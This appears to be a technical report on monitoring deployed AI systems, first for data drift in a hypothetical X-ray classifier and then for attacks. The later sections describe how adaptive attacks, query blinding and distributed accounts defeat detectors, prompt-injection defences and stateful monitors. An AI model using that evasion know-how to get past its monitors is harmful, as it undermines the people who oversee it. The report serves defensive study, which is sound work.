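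### Choosing a baseline and a quantity to watch

Engineers call the earlier data the reference window. The labelled images from the release test are a natural choice, but if they came from other hospitals, a drift test may raise an alarm on the first day. Images from the customers' first month avoid that problem, but any fault in that month becomes part of the baseline. The company could also compare each month with the one before, but this hides slow drift. A classifier that loses half a point of sensitivity a month looks stable in every comparison but is 15 points worse after two and a half years.

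The company also has to decide how long a window of recent data to compare. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) treats the length as a compromise, because short windows are noisy and long ones delay detection. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that the choice of window makes drift detection ill-posed. For example, a hospital sees more chest infections in winter, so a test comparing January with July will find drift, while one comparing January with the previous January may find none.

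Engineers can monitor four kinds of quantity: raw inputs, internal representations, outputs and ground truth. An X-ray has about 50,000 pixels, so engineers usually reduce the raw inputs to a few figures such as average brightness and sharpness. The blurring would have shown up in the sharpness figure but not in average brightness. An internal representation is the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes for an image, and it captures features that nobody thought to measure. Outputs are the easiest to monitor because they are already in the logs. Only ground truth measures performance directly, but it is the hardest to obtain.

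*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several of these options on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using simulated shifts such as added noise, rotation and the removal of one class. Monitoring the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a similar result for medical images. However, the X-ray classifier produces a single score per image, which leaves much less to compare than the ten probabilities per image in the main experiments of *Failing Loudly*.

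### Comparing two batches of data

Banks commonly use the population stability index to check whether current customers resemble those in the data behind a credit model. The provider sorts a quantity into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the share of the reference data in bin j and Pⱼ is the share of the recent data. The index is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. By the customary rule, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

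With two bins, flagged and unflagged, the fall from 14% to 13.25% gives

(0.1325 − 0.14) ln(0.1325 / 0.14) + (0.8675 − 0.86) ln(0.8675 / 0.86) ≈ 0.0005.

This is about 200 times too small to reach 0.1. Loss of sensitivity alone could never trigger the alarm. A classifier that missed every collapsed lung would still flag 9.5% of images because of false positives, and the index would be only 0.02. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the batches, and the rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size.

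A conventional significance test takes sample size into account. Over the 20,000 pooled images, the fall to 13.25% is about three standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly once in 450 months. At one hospital, the same fall is only half a standard error. The pooled result assumes that the company knows the old share exactly. If it compares one month with another, both figures are uncertain and the gap shrinks to 2.2 standard errors.

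The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the scores themselves, without bins. For every possible score s, the provider calculates the share of images that score s or less, written F(s), and finds the largest gap between the two batches:

D = max over s of |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|.

If the blurring changes only the scores of images with a collapsed lung, which make up 5% of all images, the true gap can't exceed 5 percentage points. With 500 recent images and a large reference set, D has to reach about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level, so one hospital's test would usually miss the failure. With 20,000 images in each batch, a D of 1.4 points is significant.

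Large samples create the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Few bankers would care about this change, but the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large about once in 700 comparisons. The test also handles only one quantity at a time, so it can miss a change in the relationship between two quantities.

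Maximum mean discrepancy compares many quantities at once. It uses a similarity function, or kernel, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Here σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The provider then calculates

MMD² = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches.

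If nothing has changed, an image resembles those in the other batch as much as those in its own, and the terms roughly cancel. To judge whether a value is unusually high, the provider shuffles the images between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled value is as large. The method suits internal representations, where the change may lie in a combination of numbers. But two batches of 20,000 images require about 800 million pairwise comparisons. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) also finds that the test becomes less likely to detect a real difference as the number of quantities grows.

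A provider can also train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse this approach. The provider labels the reference images 0 and the recent ones 1, trains on part of the mixture and measures accuracy on the rest. If the batches come from the same distribution, accuracy on n held-out images varies around 50% with a standard error of 1 / (2√n). With 500 held-out images, anything above about 53.7% is significant at the 5% level. If the true accuracy is 50% plus ε, the probability of detecting the difference is approximately

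Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. For ε = 0.05 and n = 500, this is 72%.

The second classifier would probably detect the blurring, which affects every image. But it would detect a harmless new logo just as well, because its accuracy measures only how easily it can tell the batches apart. It also needs enough training data, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it did badly with 100 or fewer recent images.

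### Tests that accumulate evidence

A monthly test starts afresh each time, so a small fall that recurs every month may never trigger it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the shortfalls. The method goes back to work that E. S. Page published in 1954, and factories have used it for decades. To watch for a fall in the flag rate, the provider calculates

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + μ − x(t) − k]

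and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here x(t) is the share flagged in month t, μ is the expected share, and k is an allowance that stops small random shortfalls from building up. Quality managers already have a standard for this method, ISO 7870-4, which iTeh Standards' *Control charts* page describes as covering decision rules and average run lengths. The average run length is the typical time until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has, as *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) explains.

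For one hospital, with everything measured in standard errors and with k = 0.25 and h = 8, the usual approximation gives one false alarm about every 740 months. If sensitivity alone falls to 75%, CUSUM raises an alarm after about 30 months on average. A separate test each month with the same false-alarm rate would take about 170 months, or 14 years. CUSUM is much faster but still far too slow for a hospital, because 500 images a month contain so little information about sensitivity. If specificity also falls enough to keep the share flagged at 14%, CUSUM has no shortfall to accumulate and cannot detect the change.

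*KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease and an artificial shift in each. A limit of four standard deviations detected 41 of the 48 shifts but raised 59 false alarms. A limit of eight reduced the false alarms to 11, but it detected only 38 shifts and increased the median detection delay from zero to two monitoring windows.

CUSUM can track errors instead of flags if the provider has diagnoses, but doctors' behaviour can distort the result. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated more of the patients a model flagged as they came to trust it. An ordinary CUSUM on the error rate raised far too many false alarms. A version that estimated what outcomes would have been without treatment, as Ansari and colleagues' correction does, kept false alarms to the intended rate.

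CUSUM needs a fixed baseline. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts its own window. It keeps a run of recent values and considers the ways of splitting them into an older part of n₀ values and a newer part of n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√[ln(4n / δ) / (2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

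it reports a change and drops the older part. The number δ limits the probability of a false alarm. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to guess in advance how fast drift will happen.

ADWIN's guarantee can make it miss small changes. With 20,000 images before the blurring, 20,000 after, and δ = 0.05, the averages must differ by about 2.7 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. A tighter formula that uses the variance of the data lowers this to about 1.9 points, still more than twice the fall in the flag rate. ADWIN works better when it tracks a quantity that changes a lot, such as the error rate among confirmed cases.

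### False alarms and harmless drift

A provider that monitors everything will get many false alarms. If the X-ray company tests 30 features at each of its 40 hospitals every month, at the 1% significance level, it runs 1,200 tests and should expect 12 false alarms a month when nothing has changed. Staff who investigate these alarms month after month and find nothing wrong will eventually stop investigating them.

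The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month to 5%, each test must use a level of 0.05 / 1,200, or about 0.004%. A feature then has to move by 4.1 standard errors to trigger an alarm, compared with 2.6 before, and the company needs about twice as much data to detect the same shift with 80% probability. The company could instead monitor fewer features.

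Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by running each detector daily for 30 days on census records with 14 features and no drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index passed its alarm level of 0.2 every day. With 100 records it did so on 29 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Random variation explains much of this, because with ten bins and 50 records the expected index is about 9/50, or 0.18, even without drift. A daily index would therefore be useless for a hospital that sends 500 X-rays a month, or about 17 a day.

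A detector that raises few alarms may be missing real drift. When Singh shifted people's recorded ages by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days. Maximum mean discrepancy, with its default settings, almost never did, probably because the other 13 features hid the change. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it, so the experiment is weak evidence for that claim.

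Some alarms are correct but unimportant. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had treated the split as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did not harm the classifier.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest investigating an alarm with the classifier that separates old data from new. The provider ranks recent images by how confidently this classifier identifies them as new, has an expert label the top ones, and checks whether the product gets them right. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. A radiologist who looked at the X-ray company's top 20 images would probably notice the blurring immediately and could then ask the hospitals about their scanner software.

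### Estimating accuracy without ground truth

Drift may or may not be harmful, so a provider would like to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled images. Most methods use the model's confidence, which for the X-ray classifier is the larger of the score and one minus the score.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The provider first uses labelled test data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of images below it equals the error rate. The X-ray classifier is wrong on 10% of its test images, so the company looks for the confidence that 10% of those images fall below, which might be 0.7. If 12% of next month's images fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate is correct as long as the two shares stay equal, even if the images below the threshold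 aren't the ones the classifier gets wrong.

The difference of confidences method estimates the fall in a model's accuracy from the fall in its average confidence. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found that it cut estimation error by more than 46% on several difficult image collections. They also found that distances between distributions, including maximum mean discrepancy, did not reliably predict accuracy. Garg and colleagues later found that their own method was two to four times as accurate as previous ones.

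Each method depends on an assumption that the provider can't check without labels:

| Method | Estimate | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Accuracy equals the average confidence | Of new images with 80% confidence, 80% are correct, and likewise at other levels |
| Difference of confidences | Accuracy has fallen as much as average confidence | Confidence and accuracy fall together |
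| Average thresholded confidence | Error equals the share below the old threshold | The old threshold still matches the error rate |
| Reweighting by inputs | Old labelled images count more if they resemble new ones | Covariate shift, with every kind of new image present in the old data |
| Reweighting by classes | Old labelled images count more if their class has become commoner | Label shift |

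These estimates would help little with the blurred X-rays, because overall error rises by only 1.5 points. If the blurring also makes the classifier label collapsed lungs as healthy with high confidence, the share of low-confidence images may not rise at all.

No method can avoid such assumptions. After the scanner update, the hospitals send 20,000 images, and the classifier leaves 17,200 unflagged. Blurring has made some of these images ambiguous, so the same faint line could be a skin fold or the edge of a lung. The same images and scores could therefore occur whether 100 or 250 of the unflagged patients have a collapsed lung. A method that uses only the old labelled data, the new images and the scores must produce the same estimate in both cases. If it estimates 175 misses, it is wrong by 75 either way. Collecting millions more unlabelled images wouldn't help.

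Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, a provider can determine its accuracy on new data only if the old labelled data and the new inputs leave exactly one possibility for p(y | x), the chance of each answer given the image. Assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift is enough, but the provider has to know which applies and can't learn that from unlabelled images. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for models that output a set of possible answers. When the mix of classes and the appearance of each class both change, the provider must measure how often the set contains the right answer or make a further assumption.

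### Auditing a labelled sample

The provider can settle the matter by having radiologists label a random sample of recent images. The size of the sample depends on how large a fall the provider wants to detect. If sensitivity was s₀ and has fallen to s₁, the number of true cases needed is approximately

n = {[1.645 √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 √(s₁(1 − s₁))] / (s₀ − s₁)}².

The number 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% probability of detecting the fall (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 75%, the formula gives about 33 cases. With 5% of images showing a collapsed lung, a random sample needs about 660 images to contain that many. The company would act if the classifier had missed seven or more of the 33. (An exact calculation for this rule gives a false-alarm rate of 4% and a detection rate of 75%, slightly below the target.)

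| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Random images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 253 | 5,060 |
| 80% | 69 | 1,380 |
| 75% | 33 | 660 |
| 70% | 20 | 400 |

A sample of 660 images is about 3% of a month's work across the 40 hospitals, or 16 or 17 images from each. That is a manageable number to label, and the sample can detect the fall even if specificity has also slipped and the share of images flagged hasn't changed. But it measures only the average across hospitals. To detect the same fall at each hospital separately, the company would have to label 26,400 images, more than all the hospitals send in a month. It could instead label 55 images per hospital each month and wait a year for the result. The sample also has to include unflagged images, because that is where the missed cases are.

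Unlabelled data can make an audit somewhat more efficient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply provisional labels and a small audited sample to correct them. In the simplest version,

estimated error = disagreement on unlabelled images + (true error on audited images − disagreement on audited images),

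where disagreement is how often the product and the second model give different answers. Suppose they disagree on 8% of the unlabelled images. On the audited images they disagree on 9%, and the product is wrong on 12%. The estimated error is then 8% + 3%, or 11%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however bad that model is, but a better one makes the estimate more precise.

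Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per time step. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When they monitored a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

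The savings are modest. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, which many providers would consider high. And because the method tracks average error since monitoring began, a long good record delays the alarm. If a product's error rate rises by 10 points after two good years, and the provider tolerates an increase of two points, the average takes another six months to pass the limit.

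### How detectors compare

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, divides methods for detecting concept drift into those that track errors and those that compare distributions. Methods that compare distributions need no labels, but the review notes that the shifts they detect may not affect performance.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, 50 times for each kind of drift. Two methods that track errors, SEED and STEPD, were the most consistent. ADWIN's average rank for sudden drift was between 4.1 and 7.6, depending on the kind of change, and CUSUM's was between 5.6 and 11.9. Most detectors did worse when the drift was gradual.

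ABCD(X), a detector that monitors only the inputs, ranked first in every dataset when the researchers suddenly reordered the input features. When they changed the correct answers for one class and left the inputs alone, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14, because monitoring inputs can't reveal a change that leaves them the same. The benchmark also gave the error-tracking detectors every correct answer immediately, whereas the X-ray company gets few diagnoses, and late. The benchmark's ranking is therefore a poor guide for most medical products, though it is a good one for a business with fast feedback, such as one that predicts clicks.

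*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) compared drift detectors on data from connected devices. On one dataset, SCSD missed only 2% of drift events but raised 1,650 false alarms, while STUDD raised only 30 false alarms but missed 96% of events. ADWIN missed 56%, and maximum mean discrepancy missed 66%. Buyers need both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to judge a detector.

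### Language-model systems

Language-model products have more parts that can drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the connected tools and the rules for refusing requests. Successive messages in a conversation also depend on one another, so formulas that assume independent observations, like those above, can give the wrong false-alarm rate.

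Changes in user prompts can greatly reduce a language model's performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) trained 81 models and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a later period, another group of users or another region. Performance fell by 73% on average. The researchers were especially concerned with models specialised for narrow groups, so a general-purpose commercial model may lose much less.

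Ordinary software monitoring rarely reveals drift, because a worse answer doesn't produce an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of answers, their similarity in meaning to earlier ones, and task-specific quality measures. It describes a silent change to GPT-4 in 2023 that triggered no monitoring alerts and was discovered about a week later through developers' forum posts.

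A provider can also send the same test prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the original distribution of answers and measuring how far later distributions are from it. Suppose the X-ray company asks its supplier's language model 100 times whether a referral letter is urgent, and gets "urgent" 10 times. A month later, it asks another 100 times and gets "urgent" 20 times. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers is 0.10. That is only about two standard errors, so the company should repeat the test before complaining to the supplier. Fixed prompts can reveal a change in the model but not in what users ask.

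Monitoring real prompts raises a privacy problem. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that monitors a product with hundreds of millions of users by analysing structured descriptions of their queries instead of the text. Some of the characteristics in these descriptions were related to user satisfaction. The researchers have yet to link these characteristics to measures of quality in live use, so for now the system is better at detecting that queries have changed than at showing whether the answers have got worse.

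Few monitoring systems report what they could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The researchers measured how much apparent drift is noise and confirmed that two samples from the same model showed no difference. Training a model on harmful advice produced a much larger shift than training it on correct advice. When the method detects no drift, it gives an upper limit on how much could have gone undetected. The X-ray company could do the same with its audits. If a sample of 660 images raises no alarm, the company could report that the audit might easily have missed a fall to 85%.

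## Monitoring a deployed system for attacks

An audit of 660 random images can reveal a fall in sensitivity that affects many patients, but it will usually miss an attack on a few. If an attacker alters five of the 20,000 X-rays that the 40 hospitals send in a month, the sample has about a 15% chance of including at least one of them. If it does, the radiologist who labels the altered image will see that the classifier missed a collapsed lung. This looks like any other miss, so to find attacks, a provider also has to look for traces of the attacker.

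CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard defines detection broadly. It includes attempted attacks as well as successful ones, at any time from training to daily operation. A provider can look in several places:

| Where the provider looks | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | Altered images or hidden instructions of a familiar kind | Attacks designed to pass the check |
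| Queries over time | The many similar queries that a black-box attack needs | Attacks prepared on a private copy or spread over many accounts |
| Outputs and actions | Leaked secrets and forbidden actions | Wrong answers that look ordinary |
| Data and model files | Changes since the provider recorded the originals | Poison that was there from the start |
| Reports from outside | Attacks on other companies | Attacks that nobody has noticed |

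### Checks on single inputs

An input check is usually a second model or a statistical test that examines each input. The X-ray company could train such a check on normal and attacked images, and have the product withhold its answer whenever the check flags an image. This seems easier than making the classifier robust, because the check doesn't have to detect a collapsed lung.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors of this sort. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was there. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures.

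A detector is robust on an image if the product classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either classifies it correctly or rejects it. Tramèr proved that such a detector can be used to build a classifier that correctly classifies every version within ε/2 without rejecting any.

In this example, ε is four grey levels per pixel. An attacker changes an X-ray x by up to two levels and submits the result, x′. The new classifier runs the detector on x′ and uses its answer if there is one. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches the images within two levels of x′ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that answer. The search always succeeds, because the original x lies within two levels of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most two levels from x′, so it is at most four from x. The detector is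 robust at that distance, so its answer for that image is right. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, since a code that can detect four errors in a message can correct two.

A detector's accuracy under attack implies that a classifier can be equally accurate against attacks half as long, so claims about detectors can be checked against what researchers know about classifiers. One detector's developers claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks of total length 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best one known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied breakthroughs in classification that their developers had never claimed. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks.

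The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors. For a deep network, the search is far too slow to run, so a practical detector need not lead to a practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that extra computing time alone would make classifiers much more robust, but nobody has proved this. A detector can also usefully cover changes twice as large as a classifier can. The proof requires a true measure of distance, in which two steps of two levels never add up to more than four. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the proof doesn't apply to stickers. It also doesn't apply to monitoring that uses information beyond the image, such as who sent it and what else they sent.

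### Detectors against attackers who adapt

Developers of language-model products use input checks to catch injected instructions and jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. These checks have fared much like the image detectors. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

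Human attackers succeeded more often than an automated search. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Other studies found the same pattern. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on one small model. The best attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. The adaptive figure comes from 40 cases that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, which may explain part of the gap.

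A few detectors have withstood attacks so far. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that an attack tailored to its detector never succeeded. But many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had excellent results in their developers' tests, so outsiders need to attack SelfGrader before a provider relies on it. A detector is itself a model, so an attacker can search for an input that fools both the detector and the product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

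### Patterns across queries

An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores needs thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for this repetition. The provider stores a numerical summary of every query and compares each new one with the earlier ones. If two are too similar, the provider can reject the query or ban the account. The paper also introduced query blinding, a countermeasure in which the attacker disguises the queries so that they no longer resemble one another.

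Later systems went through the same cycle. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so an attacker with several accounts could continue. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) recounts how other researchers then got past Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback, since each rejection revealed that a query had been too similar to an earlier one.

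Harmless queries can be similar too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. An intensive care unit that X-rays the same patient every morning could cause false alarms in the same way. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false alarms and evasions to comparing queries one pair at a time.

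Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's Claude models for training their own. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

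A careful attacker can remove those connections. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied what a provider could still detect from the queries alone. The study hid simulated campaigns in real chatbot traffic. A monitor that searched for groups of accounts sharing unusual topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that analyzed each account separately caught almost none. When the attacker mixed in ordinary questions, the most robust monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks.

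These campaigns were unusually prominent, because the 50 hostile accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test. When these accounts made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no usable monitor. Innocent customers who used several accounts to test the model on a standard set of maths questions triggered the alarm about 80% of the time, as often as real copying did. An attacker who started slowly could also become part of the baseline, which made every monitor much less sensitive. The X-ray company has an easier task because it has only 40 customers and knows who they are. Its main worry is someone using a stolen hospital login.

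### Outputs and actions

Checking a model's output can work even when the model has been fooled. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures and tried more than 20,000 times to extract secrets from language models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter works well if the developer knows exactly what must stay secret. It would do little for the X-ray classifier, because nothing in a "healthy" result shows whether it is correct.

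Providers of agents can also restrict what a compromised model can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every action an agent requests against fixed rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one attack template. The researchers also warn that developers have tested most systems of this kind mainly on fixed attacks, which is how the early detectors gained their good reputations. Restrictions can also make an agent less useful. A similar system, CaMeL, completed 77% of test tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

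If the rules only allow the language model that sorts referral letters to label them "urgent" or "routine", a hidden instruction to email the patient's records to a stranger fails. The attempt also triggers an unusually reliable alarm, because a letter without hidden instructions would almost never cause the model to request that action. But a hidden instruction to label the letter "routine" still works, because the rules permit that label.

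### Data and supplied models

The X-ray classifier's file should never change between updates. When the classifier passes its release tests, the company can calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered even one weight. Each hospital's installation can recalculate the hash every day and compare it with the original. It can also run a few fixed test images and compare their scores with those from the release tests, which may reveal tampering elsewhere, such as in the software that prepares the images.

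A matching hash is no evidence that the original file was safe. A supplier's digital signature proves who supplied a model, but not that its training data were clean. Spot checks on training data can miss a small amount of poison. If an attacker has planted 250 images among a million, a doctor who rereads 1,000 random images has only a 22% chance of seeing any of them. Even then, the doctor may find nothing wrong if the attacker left the labels correct. Records of where each batch of data came from are more useful, because they let the company remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised.

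A provider also has to know which models its product contains. For *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk*, Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart (2024) interviewed a security expert who had examined a car braking system with about 20 sensors, all of which used machine learning. According to the expert, the safety engineers who had to approve the system believed that the vehicle contained no machine learning. Engineers who believe this would have no reason to ask a supplier about poisoned data.

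### Ten attacks in a million requests

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector that catches 95% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 comes from an actual attack. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, to find nine or ten attacks.

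More generally, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of requests that are hostile, s is the share of hostile requests that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Raising s to 100% would add only half an attack to the total. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

Actual detectors can be much worse than this one. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guardrails, models that screen the text going into or out of a product, on 13 public datasets. The guardrails missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. A 6% rate would mean 60,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, though the rate may be lower in everyday use, where fewer requests resemble attacks.

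A second check on the flagged requests helps enormously. It can be slow and expensive, because it handles only 1% of the traffic. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, the numbers become:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |

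The reviewer now needs about 18 hours instead of 1,700, but roughly one more attack goes undetected. These figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the detector. If both are similar models given the same text, they will tend to produce the same false alarms, and an attack that evades one may also evade the other.

Another option is to count alarms per account. If the million requests come from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, a harmless account triggers one false alarm on average. An account that sent all ten hostile requests would trigger about ten alarms. A rule that reports any account with seven or more alarms would almost always catch it, and would report fewer than one harmless account on average. This assumes that false alarms are spread at random across accounts, which they often aren't. For example, someone who teaches computer security may regularly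 write requests that look suspicious. The rule also fails if the attacker sends each hostile request from a different account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) combined both ideas to catch people who split a cyberattack into innocent-looking tasks for AI agents. The monitor scores each request and groups similar requests from different accounts. A language model then looks more closely at a request if it is fairly suspicious on its own or if enough evidence has built up in its group. The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

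With 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every hostile one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87%, compared with 75% for the standard one at a similar false-alarm rate. The example of ten attacks in a million requests has about 100,000 harmless requests for every attack, a far higher ratio than Brown and colleagues tested.

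The X-ray company would take more than four years to process a million images. With the original detector, it would receive about 200 false alarms a month, or five per hospital, and one real alarm about every five months. Radiologists could easily find time for five extra images a month, but they may stop looking carefully, as with false drift alarms.

### Making attacks more expensive

Supporters of detection argue that monitoring is worthwhile if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or less rewarding, even if a determined attacker will eventually succeed. Khilar's results partly support this. When Khilar trained small models on the answers from each attack campaign, the models for campaigns that had escaped every monitor gained at most 42% as much skill as those for an easily detected campaign.

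Rate limits make attacks harder by restricting how often an attacker can query the system. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Limiting an attacker to ten attempts instead of a hundred would cut the success rate by almost half, unless the attacker could open more accounts. If the X-ray company limited each hospital to twice its normal number of images, a simple black-box attack of 50,000 queries would take at least four years from a single hospital's account.

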